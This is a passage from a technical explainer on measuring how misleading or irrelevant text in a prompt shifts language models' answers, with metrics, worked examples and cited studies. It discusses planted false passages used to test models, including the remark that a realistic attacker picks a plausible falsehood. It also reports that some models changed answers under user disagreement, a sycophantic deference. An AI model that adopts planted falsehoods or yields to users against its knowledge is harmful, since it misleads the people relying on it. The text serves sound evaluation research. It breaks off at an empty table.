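Smaller samples make the scores less precise, but the bigger problem is that the remaining questions are no longer typical. They are easy for the model, and if every model has to pass, they are easy even for the weakest one. The advantage of requiring every model to pass is that their scores come from the same questions.

Whether to remove lucky guesses depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether false text can overturn a model's knowledge should remove them. Someone who runs a search assistant may care more about how often a bad page will turn a right answer into a wrong one. Because users ask about obscure facts as well as familiar ones, a VR from firmly known facts alone would probably be too optimistic for that purpose. A good compromise is to keep all the questions and report VR separately for answers that the model gave five times out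 of five, four times out of five, and so on. This would also show whether false text mainly changes answers that the model gave less consistently.

### How much randomness an answer can take

Counting repeated answers gives a rough idea of how firmly a model has learned a fact. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) proposes a finer measure, the Factual Robustness Score (FRS). FRS involves no passages, so it has little to do with factual robustness (FR), the average of VR and RR, despite the similar name.

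It combines two quantities. One is the entropy H of the model's probabilities when it produces the answer, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that ten possible next words or word pieces are equally likely. The other is the breaking temperature t_b. Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, so Fastowski and colleagues raise it from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and draw ten answers at each step. The breaking temperature is the first at which fewer than half are correct. The score is

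f = (1 − H)^d · (t_b + 1) − H/(t_b + 1)

FRS = (f + 1)/(f + 2)

where d sets how heavily the score penalizes uncertainty. The second line only squeezes f into the range from 0 to 1.

The imaginary model in the Normans example gave the correct centuries a probability of 40% and the other three options 35%, 15% and 10%. It is right about 55% of the time at temperature 0.4 and about 48% at 0.6, so its breaking temperature is 0.6. Its entropy on this scale is about 0.54, and with d = 1 its FRS is about 0.58. If it had given the correct centuries 97% and the other options 1% each, it would still be right about 77% of the time at temperature 2.0. It would then never break in the tested range, and its FRS would be 1. A single answer at temperature 0 would be correct in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

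Fastowski and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. With d = 1, the average FRS ranged from 0.76 for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-14B. Larger models did not always score higher, since Qwen-2.5-3B scored 0.86 and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.81. Answers that were numbers or places were the most stable, and names of people were the least stable. The researchers suggest that this is partly because names are longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

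A fact that breaks at 2.0 can score at most 0.8, while one that never breaks scores 1. Qwen-2.5-14B's average of 0.94 therefore means that at least two thirds of its facts never broke. Because those facts all score 1, the score can't show which of them are the most stable.

The facts were also included in the test after one correct answer at temperature 0, the same weak criterion that Ying and colleagues used. It does less harm here because the models answered in their own words, so blind guesses were rarely correct, and because an unstable answer gets a low score instead of counting as knowledge. But FRS measures how well an answer withstands random sampling, and the answer may not withstand a persuasive false passage equally well. Comparing FRS with VR question by question would show how closely the two are related.

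### Right answer, wrong year

A model can also answer a question correctly every time without knowing the relevant fact. If it always answers "Barack Obama" when asked who was president of the United States in a given year, it will be right about 2011 and wrong about 1998. Repeating the 2011 question wouldn't reveal that the model gives the same answer for every year.

In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) test whether a model knows a fact by changing the date in the question. For each of 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period, they compare the probability the model gives the answer when the date is correct and when it is incorrect. Each fact has on average about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, which are years, months or single days, and the researchers compare only dates of the same type. The win rate is the share of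 comparisons in which the probability is higher with the correct date.

The best five of the 18 models had average win rates between 72% and 83%, well above the 50% expected by chance. But the most robust model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B, won every comparison for only 6% of the facts.

The 6% is the share of facts for which the model won every comparison, so it shouldn't be read as the share the model knows. The average numbers of dates imply roughly 270 comparisons per fact. If these were independent, a model that won 99% of them would win them all for only about 7% of the facts. They aren't independent, so the calculation is only an illustration. The win rate is a better guide to how much the model knows, while the strict score shows how often it makes no errors.

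Models sometimes choose dates far from the correct period even for facts they appear to know well, where one would expect them to confuse only dates near its beginning or end. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that, among facts with a win rate of at least 95%, 9% of the incorrect dates that beat a correct one were at least three full periods away from the middle of the correct period. For Obama's eight years in office, that would mean a date in early 1989 or before.

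Knowledge of a fact also didn't carry over reliably between types of date. When one of the five most robust models got every comparison right for a fact with one type of date, such as years, it failed to do so with another type 38% of the time. So even if a model gets every year right, it may not have a stable answer for a false passage to change when the question names a particular month.

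## Did the false text cause the wrong answer?

A model may know an answer fairly well and still give a different one the next time. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked GPT-5.4 which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, and it correctly answered Liverpool. It answered Napoli when the prompt also contained a few thousand meaningless strings such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju". If the added text had been an article arguing for Napoli, a test of VR would have counted the same change of answer as a successful deception.

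VR, ASR and TASR count every lost answer as an effect of the false text. To find how many losses the text caused, an experimenter has to know how many answers the model would have lost without it.

### Right answers that don't come back

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model is right 95% of the time on half of them and 50% of the time on the other half. When the experimenter asks each question once, the model gets about 475 of the first half right and 250 of the second, so its known set contains 725 questions. If the experimenter asks those 725 again with the same prompt, the model gets about 451 and 125 right, or 576 in total. Without reading any false text, it has lost 149 answers, which is an ASR of 21%.

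The model hasn't become worse, because its gains on the unknown set cancel its losses on the known set and the total stays at 725. The unknown set contains 275 questions, most of which the model gets right half of the time. If the experimenter asks these again too, with no evidence in the prompt, the model gets about 149 right, an RR of 54%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group picked for doing well once will usually do less well the next time, because luck helped some of its members get in and they can't count on the same luck again. If s is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the expected loss from simply asking again is

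loss = (average of s(1 − s)) / (average of s)

where both averages cover all the questions. The loss is zero only if the model gets every question either always right or always wrong. A stricter entry rule makes it smaller. If a question needed five correct answers out of five to enter the known set, the imaginary model would lose about 7% of its known answers on the next try instead of 21%. Even the 100 answers per question that KScope collects would leave some loss.

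Real models show the same effect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong, and collected 21 answers per story. They then replayed a conversation containing one of those answers, added a line in which the user disagreed, and asked again. As a control, they repeated each replay without the user's line. When the replayed answer was one the model rarely gave, most models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user's line said. They conclude that these changes mostly reflect regression toward the model's usual answers, not deference to the user. A known set based on one correct answer contains many answers that the model rarely gives.

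Answers also change without any pressure. In the control conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to long arithmetic problems. This rate could be higher in a typical test of VR, because the model doesn't see its closed-book answer when the experimenter asks again. The replays kept the earlier answer in the conversation, which made changes on the moral questions far less common than they would be between independent answers.

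However, regression can't explain all of the changed answers. On stories where all 21 answers had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than in the control.

### What temperature 0 hides

Many of these tests run at temperature 0, where asking the 725 questions again with the same prompt should change nothing. The regression may still occur because the run with false text uses a different prompt.

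If 100 questions each have a correct option nearly tied with a wrong one, and the correct option comes out ahead under about half of all reasonable wordings, then about 50 enter the known set under the experimenter's wording. Any text added to the prompt works like a new wording, so about 25 of those 50 then drop out. The result still depends on luck, but now in the choice of wording instead of the random draw of the answer.

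Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often models change their answers when the added text is neutral. They added the phrase "Please answer this question:" to multiple-choice questions at temperature 0. Ten models changed between 1.1% and 4.2% of their answers, and Chua and Evans give 1%–5% as the general range. They attribute these background changes to sensitivity to the prompt and to models not always repeating their answers even at temperature 0. When the added text instead claimed that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, the models switched 7.0% to 18.7% of their answers to that option. Background changes can't account for most of those switches.

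The background rate differs greatly between models, so it would be a mistake to simply subtract 5% from every ASR. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked three OpenAI models the same multiple-choice questions twice, with identical prompts and one-letter replies. They also measured how often the answers changed when they reordered the options.

| Model | Answers changed, same prompt (%) | Answers changed, options reordered (%) |
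|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question did. Someone who had run only the reordered version would have attributed every change to the order of the options. Ok and colleagues could read the probabilities of open models, and found that those models' answers were most likely to change when the two leading options had similar probabilities.

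### Adding meaningless words

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested how much more they vary when the prompt includes text that carries no information. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, excluding English words, and combined them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word). They placed these contexts before multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and before questions from Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which models answer in their own words.

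Let s_i0 be the model's chance of answering question i correctly without added text, and s_ij its chance with context j. The average effect of M contexts on the question is

Δ_i = (1/M) · Σ s_ij − s_i0, summed over the M contexts

A positive Δ_i means that the nonsense helped. Averaging Δ_i over all N questions gives the change in accuracy, but gains and losses cancel in that average. Instability (INS) therefore ignores the sign:

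INS = (1/N) · Σ |Δ_i|, summed over the N questions

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss on the tenth of questions where the model's accuracy fell most. If these are m questions, then

WTD = −(1/m) · Σ Δ_i, summed over those m questions

Zhang and colleagues estimated a model's chance of answering each question correctly from 20 answers without added text and 20 with it, two for each of the ten contexts. They sampled all answers at temperature 1.

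Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If a model has a 50% chance of being right both with and without the nonsense, two sets of 20 answers will typically differ by about 13 percentage points. INS counts that difference as instability whether accuracy rises or falls. WTD is affected even more because it selects the questions with the largest apparent losses, which are partly due to chance, so regression to the mean applies here too.

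To correct for this, the researchers estimated a noise floor, the value each measure would take from random sampling alone. They drew answers at random from a question's 20 no-context answers, treating some as the baseline and others as if they had come from the ten contexts. Any difference between the groups was due to chance, because all of these answers came from the same condition. They did this 1,000 times, averaged the resulting INS and WTD, and subtracted the averages from the observed values.

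These are the results on 500 MMLU-Pro questions for three models with reasoning turned off. INS is already corrected. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | INS | WTD observed | WTD noise floor | WTD corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
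| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |

Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 and fell by a few points for GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3. But on the 50 questions where Mistral did worst, nonsense lowered its accuracy by about 47 points. Results were similar on GPQA, the other multiple-choice collection, where the corrected WTD was 12.2 for GPT-5.5, 21.7 for GPT-5.4 and 53.2 for Mistral.

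About half of the observed WTD for GPT-5.5 was noise, so a study without this correction would have reported about twice the damage. The correction may be slightly too large. When the added text has real effects, fewer of the worst questions are there because of bad luck, so the noise in the tail is smaller than the floor. Zhang and colleagues also tried using half of the answers to select the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This gave a WTD of 12.0 for GPT-5.5, 29.0 for GPT-5.4 and 51.8 for Mistral, each a little higher than the corrected figure. The same split would work for a known set, with one set of answers used to select the questions and a separate set used as the baseline.

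INS is the sum of the gains and losses, and the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, so the gains and losses can be calculated from these two figures. For GPT-5.4, the losses are about 3.4 points and the gains about 1.3. Nonsense text made the model lose around 4% of its correct answers, beyond those it would have lost through random sampling. The same model lost far more, 36%, to false medical sentences in MedMisBench, though the questions and reasoning settings were different. Irrelevant text probably explains only a small part of a large ASR, but it could explain most of a small one.

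Nonsense text can also inflate RR. Adding it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points. If the added text had contained the correct answers, this gain would have looked like an effect of the evidence.

### Which answers change, and whether reasoning helps

The fragile questions differ from model to model, so they can't be removed from a test in advance. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two halves of one model's own answers gave changes that correlated at 0.73 on average, so noisy measurements don't explain the lack of correlation between models. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to show a change than clear ones. Questions that the model had initially answered less consistently showed more change, but the correlation was only 0.21 once the researchers used separate answers to measure consistency and change. The background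 therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

Which questions are affected also depends on the length and kind of irrelevant text. Even 10 tokens of nonsense had some effect on GPT-5.4, but the questions affected were almost unrelated to those affected by 10,000 tokens (a correlation of 0.08). Random web pages and earlier exchanges about other questions also changed answers, and the questions they affected overlapped only partly with those affected by nonsense.

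Reasoning before answering made models more stable. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, both INS and WTD fell sharply and nearly matched those of GPT-5.5. Raising effort from medium to high did not lower WTD further for either model. Telling GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning, to think step by step lowered its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The drop was probably smaller on SimpleQA because a model can catch a slip in a calculation by working through it again, while more thinking does less to recover a fact it can't remember.

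GPT-5.4 made a small slip of this kind when asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 with reasoning off. It began with the wrong option, 19, whether or not the prompt included the nonsense text. Without the text, it worked out the sum in its explanation and corrected itself to 20, but with the text, its explanation ended with "11 + 9 = 19".

### Landing on the planted answer by chance

TASR includes some background changes too, because a model that changes its answer for no particular reason will sometimes land on the planted one.

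If the experimenter draws the planted answer at random from the wrong options, there is a simple correction. Suppose that a question has w wrong options. Let T be the share of known questions on which the model switches to the planted answer, and U the share on which it switches to any other wrong option. If the false text had no effect, nothing would distinguish the planted answer from the rest except the draw. Over many questions it would attract as many answers as the average of the other wrong options, which is U/(w − 1). The share beyond chance is therefore

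T − U/(w − 1)

In MedMisBench, T was 45.4% and U was 6.1%. The benchmark has 48,889 wrong options for 10,932 questions, so w averages about 4.5. Using that average, chance accounts for about 2 of the 45.4 percentage points, leaving about 44. If every question had four options, w would be 3 and chance would account for about 3 points, leaving about 42. The true figure may lie between 42 and 44, because questions with few options contribute more to chance than the average suggests.

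The correction is small on average but larger for some models. Qwen3.6-27B switched to the planted answer on 44.8% of its known questions and to another wrong option on 20.3%. For GPT-5.4 at medium effort, the figures were 34.4% and 1.7%. Qwen's TASR is about 10 points higher, but the corrected rates are about 35% for Qwen and 34% for GPT-5.4 with four options, or 39% and 34% with 4.5 wrong options. At least half of Qwen's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from its less stable answers.

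Zhou and colleagues interpret the 6.1% as "broader instability induced by misleading context". Some of it may be, but without repeating the original questions, nobody can tell how many of these errors would have occurred anyway. The model's ordinary error rate may also be higher than 6.1%, because the false sentence draws many answers that would otherwise have gone to another option. Suppose the sentence determines the answer on 42% of known questions, and on the rest the model errs at its ordinary rate, with errors spread evenly over three wrong options. That ordinary rate would have to be about 16% to produce the observed 6.1%. The false sentences would then have raised the loss from 16% to 51.5%, accounting for about 36 points of it. This is only an illustration, since the sentences may also have made the model less reliable on the other questions.

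The correction works only if the planted answer is drawn at random. Suppose a model loses 10% of its known answers when asked again, with 8 of those 10 points going to one tempting wrong option and 1 each to the two others. An experimenter who always plants the tempting option would get a T of 8% and a U of 2% from a text that had no effect. Subtracting the average of the other options would still leave 7 points of apparent influence. This situation is common, because someone designing a realistic attack would choose a plausible falsehood. The correction also can't be used on questions with only two options, like those in e-CARE, because there is no other wrong option to compare with.

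Even when the planted answer is drawn at random, a model may switch to it by chance. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open models 498 four-option questions with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. He ran each question once without a hint and counted every later switch to the hinted answer as influence, without correcting for chance. Five of the hints were text, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the models switched on about 34% of those runs, far too often for chance to explain. The sixth hint only moved the hinted answer to position A. The models switched on 186 of those 5,976 runs, or about 3%, and quite possibly most of these switches would have happened with any reordering.

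### Three runs instead of one

Measuring the background directly is a better solution, and it also works for plausible planted answers. After choosing the known set, the experimenter runs the same questions in three conditions, usually called arms. Here are invented results for 1,000 known questions.

| Arm | What the prompt contains | Correct | Planted answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The question alone, asked again | 920 | 30 | 50 |
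| Irrelevant text | The question and a passage about something else | 880 | 40 | 80 |
| Misleading text | The question and the false passage | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The content of the false passage accounts for a net loss of 380 answers, fewer than the 500 that a VR of 50% would normally be taken to mean. The model also lost 120 answers when the prompt contained an unrelated passage, and 80 when it was simply asked again.

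The repeat arm has to use new answers, because the 1,000 answers that put the questions into the known set are all correct by definition. At temperature 0, repeating the exact prompt will also produce almost no change, so the arm needs a harmless difference in wording, like the phrase Chua and Evans added.

The irrelevant passage should match the false one in length and layout, because different kinds of irrelevant text affect different questions. The instructions, including any permission to decline, should be the same in every condition. Adding a condition where the text mentions the planted answer without supporting it would help show whether the model was persuaded by the false text or just copied the answer from it.

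The same arms are useful for RR if a true passage replaces the false one. The repeat arm then shows how many wrong answers the model corrects without help.

### How many answers did the text move?

In the invented results, the number of planted answers rose from 40 to 400, so the false passage changed at least 360 answers to the planted one. It changed more than 360 if, after reading the passage, the model gave other answers to some of the original 40 questions.

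Each known question falls into one of four groups, depending on how the model would answer it in each condition. Each letter stands for one group's share of all known questions.

| | Planted answer with the false text | Another answer with the false text |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answer without it | a | d |
| Another answer without it | m | n |

The share moved to the planted answer by the false text is m. An experimenter can measure the planted-answer rate with the false text, P1 = a + m, and the rate without it, P0 = a + d. Subtracting gives m = P1 − P0 + d. Since d can't be negative, m is at least P1 − P0. It also can't be larger than P1, which contains it, or than 1 − P0, the share of questions where the model wouldn't have given the planted answer anyway. So

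P1 − P0 ≤ m ≤ the smaller of P1 and 1 − P0

If P1 is lower than P0, the lower bound is zero. With the irrelevant-text arm as the comparison, P0 is 4% and P1 is 40%, so the false passage changed between 36% and 40% of the answers to the planted one. The figure is 36% if all 40 questions that got the planted answer without the false passage also got it with the passage, and 40% if none of them did.

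P0 is easy to get wrong on the known set. The model answered all of these questions correctly in the run that selected them, so the planted-answer rate in that run was zero. Using that zero as P0 makes both bounds equal to TASR and hides the background rate.

Researchers developed such bounds for questions like how many patients a drug has cured. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) defines the quantity as the share of units that would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it. A trial can't observe this share directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. An experimenter can ask a model the same question with and without the false text, but each answer involves its own random draw, so a single pair of answers doesn't show what the model would have said without the text on the same draw.

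*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that an extra assumption can shrink the bounds to a single number. Here, if we assume that the false text never turns a model away from the planted answer, d is zero and m is exactly P1 − P0. That assumption is plausible for a text that argues for the planted answer, but it isn't certain, because a bad argument might make a model recheck the question and abandon the answer that the argument supports. Challenges can make a model check its work. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite challenges.

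Asking each question many times can narrow the bounds without this assumption. Suppose a text raises the planted-answer rate from 10% to 90% on half of the questions and lowers it from 90% to 10% on the other half. Overall, P1 and P0 are both 50%, so the text could have changed anywhere from 0% to 50% of answers to the planted one. Calculating the bounds for each question and then averaging them narrows that range to between 40% and 50%. This example is extreme, but Zhang and colleagues also found opposite effects that nearly canceled out in the average.

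### The sampling error of a VR

Even with all three arms, a small test gives an imprecise score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of questions that the researcher might have asked. For a VR based on n known questions with one answer each, the standard error is

SE = √(VR · (1 − VR) / n)

With 100 questions and a VR of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 40% to 60%. If two models are each tested on their own 100 known questions, the difference between their scores has a margin of about 14 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

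The margin of error for VR depends on the size of the known set, not the whole test. If a model can answer only 65 of 100 questions closed-book, the margin around a VR of 50% is about 12 points, compared with about 10 if it can answer all 100. Narrowing it to 3 points would take nearly 1,100 known questions.

Using the same questions in every arm makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a model answers 88 of 100 known questions correctly with irrelevant text and 50 with false text, and only 2 of those 50 were answered incorrectly with irrelevant text. The difference of 38 points then has a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 12 if each arm had used different questions.

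Collecting more answers per question reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness. If the model has a 50% chance of keeping its answer on every question after reading the false text, 20 answers per question reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 1. If it always keeps its answer on half of the questions and always changes it on the other half, only adding questions reduces the error.

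Sampling error matters little in a test as large as MedMisBench. GPT-5.4 at medium effort had about 8,900 known questions, so its VR of 63.9% has a margin of error of about 1 point. The missing repeat arm creates more uncertainty, because background changes could account for several points of the loss, and we couldn't find out how many by adding more questions.

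## Shifts in probability, and copying without persuasion

VR, ASR and TASR change only when a model's answer changes. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that lowers the probability of a model's answer from 95% to 51%. At temperature 0 the model still gives that answer, so counting changed answers shows no effect, although sampling would now produce a different answer almost half the time. Counting can also exaggerate an effect, as with the near-tied model whose recorded answer flips after a shift of three points.

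An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities can measure the shift directly.

### The persuasion score

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare the probabilities of all possible answers with and without a context. For a question q, a context c and possible answers a,

persuasion score = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln( p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ), summed over all answers

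This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. The score is never negative, and a score of 0 means the context left every probability unchanged.

Suppose a question has three possible answers: the correct one, the planted one and one other. The table shows how three imaginary contexts might change the probability a model gives each answer. The last column is a newer score, explained below.

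| | Correct | Planted | Other | Persuasion score (nats) | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | | |
| Context A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Context B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Context C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

For context A, the sum is 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.70) + 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.15) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.15), or −0.20 + 0.39 + 0, which is 0.19. The correct answer still has the highest probability in every row, so none of these contexts would affect VR at temperature 0.

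Context A moves 25 percentage points of probability from the correct answer to the planted one, and context B moves the same amount from the correct answer to the other wrong answer. Their persuasion scores are equal because the formula treats all answers alike. Context C also gets a positive score, even though it makes the model more certain of the correct answer, as a clumsy argument for a falsehood might. The name "persuasion score" is therefore a little misleading, since a text can score high without persuading the model of what it claims.

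### Susceptibility

A persuasion score belongs to one context and one question. To measure how easily the answer to a question moves in general, Du and colleagues average the persuasion scores of many contexts and call the result the question's susceptibility:

susceptibility = Σ p(c) · (persuasion score of c), summed over all contexts

where p(c) is how often each context occurs. They used 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages, each with 100 names, half of them real and half invented. For each topic they wrote 600 one-sentence contexts, and each name appeared in six.

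For any one question, 594 of the 600 contexts were about something else. Of the other six, four stated an answer and two denied one. A susceptibility score from this experiment therefore mostly measures how much a model reacts to sentences about other subjects, and a model could score high without being easy to mislead about the subject of the question.

Strictly, p(a | q) in these formulas is the average of the model's probabilities over all the contexts, not its probability when given the question alone. A model that switched to the same new answer whenever any text came before the question would therefore have zero susceptibility, because its answer wouldn't depend on which text it was given. The worked example instead uses the question alone as the baseline. Later papers also describe the score this way, and it is the more useful choice for studying false evidence.

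The results are mostly what one would expect if a model remembers some things better than others. Pythia-6.9B, an open model, was significantly less susceptible on questions about real names than on questions about invented ones in 73 of the 122 topics with open questions, and in 61 with yes–no questions. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

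Averaging over hundreds of contexts is slow, so Liu and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs none. It measures how strongly the answer probabilities react to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the question inside the model. On 48,800 questions with Llama-3-8B, this cut the computing time from ten hours to 20 minutes. For the instruction-tuned version of that model, the rank correlation with the slow method was 0.76 on open questions but only 0.47 on yes–no questions. The shortcut also failed to reproduce the difference between real and invented names, possibly because adding a passage is not a tiny change. And since it uses no contexts, it can't measure the effect of a particular false passage.

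### The targeted persuasion score

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add the direction that the persuasion score lacks. The experimenter first chooses a target, here the planted answer. The targeted persuasion score is how far the model's probabilities were from the target without the context, minus how far they are from it with the context:

targeted score = W(without context, target) − W(with context, target)

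W is the Wasserstein distance. If probabilities are piles of sand, it is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into another. The experimenter sets how much work it takes to move a given amount of sand between any two answers.

In the basic version, the target has all of its probability on the planted answer, and moving probability there costs 1 per unit regardless of where it comes from. Everything that isn't already on the planted answer has to move, so the distance is 1 − p(planted). The score is then

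(1 − p(planted | q)) − (1 − p(planted | c, q)) = p(planted | c, q) − p(planted | q)

which is the planted answer's probability with the context minus its probability without. (The paper's formula for the cost has the direction reversed, which would make every score zero, but its explanation and examples fit this version.) In the table, context A scores 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, context B scores 0, and context C scores −0.10 because it moved the model away from the planted answer.

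The basic score is the same subtraction as P1 − P0, which gives the smallest share of answers that a false text could have moved to the planted answer. If the model answers at temperature 1, the score gives this lower bound for a single question without sampling any answers, so it has no sampling error. As before, an irrelevant passage is a better baseline than the bare question.

Other costs are useful when some wrong answers are closer to the target than others. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to rate films from 0 to 9 and made the cost proportional to the distance between two ratings. If the target is 9 and a review moves all the probability from 3 to 7, the basic score is 0, but the distance-based score is 4/9, or about 0.44. A false passage about a date or a drug dose could also move a model's answer only part of the way to the target.

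### Do the scores agree with the answers?

Du and colleagues checked whether contexts with higher persuasion scores were more likely to change a model's answer. They had Pythia-6.9B answer each question with each context and sorted the answers by whether they matched the context, the model's original answer or neither. If the score works, contexts whose answer the model adopted should score higher than contexts where it kept its original answer. The difference was significant in 59% of topics for open questions but only 34% for yes–no questions.

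Both figures are low for a score that should track persuasion, especially the second. Du and colleagues suspect that single words such as "not" and "definitely" make the model more likely to answer "No" or "Yes" regardless of what the sentence means. They also note that the original answer to every yes–no question was "Yes", and that some contexts may have made the model more confident in it. Like context C, such contexts would have a high score without changing the answer, which would blur the difference between the two groups.

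The targeted score did better in its own tests, although the first test was easy to pass. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, received false sentences such as "The official language of Brazil is French" before 500 questions about official languages. The score was generally higher when the model adopted the false answer. This was almost guaranteed, because an answer can't become the most likely one unless its probability is fairly high. The score was also high in some cases where the model didn't adopt the false answer. These cases are more informative, because counting would have missed the effect.

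A second test used 100 words with four meanings each. A sentence that used a word in one of its meanings should raise the probability of that meaning, and the increase was significant for all but 31 of the 400 meanings.

To rate a film, the model read ten reviews, nine positive and one negative, with the negative one in a different position each time. The distance-based score, but not the ratings themselves, showed that the negative review had more influence when it came first or last than in the middle.

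### When the probabilities are hard to get

All of these experiments used open models, whose probabilities anyone can read. If a model returns only text, the experimenter has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers per condition, a targeted score of 0.25, like context A's, has a margin of error of about 0.12 for a single question. Averaging over many questions reduces this error to a manageable size. The persuasion score is harder to estimate from samples. It can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out, and they raise the score even when the context has no effect. Calculating it would also mean dividing by zero if an answer never appeared in the samples without the context.

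Answers of more than one word are also hard to score, because both papers approximate the model's answer by the next token it would produce. If the correct answer is "New Delhi" and the planted one is "New York", the first word is "New" either way, so both scores could be close to zero even if the passage had completely changed the answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method for adding up the probabilities of whole answers, but it needs a list of possible answers in advance. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem if the model replies with a letter.

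These scores are hardest to use with models that reason before they answer. The next token after the question is then the first word of the reasoning, so its probability reveals little about the answer. Reading the probabilities after the reasoning doesn't help much either, because by then the model has usually settled on an answer and gives it a probability near 1. The answer's real probability is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have produced, which are too many to list. It has to be estimated by running the model many times and counting the answers, as in the tests described earlier. Most of the strongest current models reason this way, so for them these scores are less of an alternative to counting than they first appear.

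### Contextual entrainment

Even a targeted score of 0.25 doesn't show that the model accepted the text's claim, because a word can become more likely just by appearing in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*.

Llama-3.1-8B and four other open models completed sentences, such as one about which continent Greece is on, with different texts placed in front. One text was a true statement of the same kind ("Japan is in Asia"), another was a true statement about something unrelated, and a third was a single random word, such as "Promotion". In every case, the word from the added text became more likely as the answer. Its probability was typically between 0.001% and 0.1% without the text, and 10 to 100 times higher with it.

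No argument or evidence can explain why "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer to a question about Greece. This increase also isn't the pattern copying described earlier, because it doesn't require any earlier wording to appear again.

Most of these probabilities were still small after the increase, so entrainment alone would rarely change a firm answer. On questions about capital cities, the word from the added text rose on average from about 1,757th to about 37th among the model's possible next words, while the correct answer stayed first. Entrainment is more likely to change the answer when the planted answer was already a close second, as a plausible falsehood may well be.

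The meaning of the text matters too. Niu and colleagues also tried false statements about other subjects, such as "Japan is in Africa" before the question about Greece. "Africa" then gained more than "Asia" had gained from the true statement. They stress that this is not a knowledge conflict, because the text isn't about Greece. A related text can help. When completing a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football", but it favored "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian came first.

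The researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For questions about capitals, they switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The copied word fell to about 1,290th place on average with the same text in the prompt, while the model's performance on other tasks barely changed. They concluded that each kind of question has its own set of heads, but two later papers found many heads that work across different kinds of question.

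### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how entrainment changes with model size. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. All are base models from 2023, with no instruction tuning.

The study measures logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. When one answer's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the odds of the first answer over the second grow by a factor of about 2.7. The "boost" in this table is how much the text raises the logit of the wrong word it contains. The "lead" is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong word's when the text is in the prompt. A negative lead means the wrong word has the higher logit on average.

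| Text before the question | Boost, 111M | Boost, 13B | Lead, 111M | Lead, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
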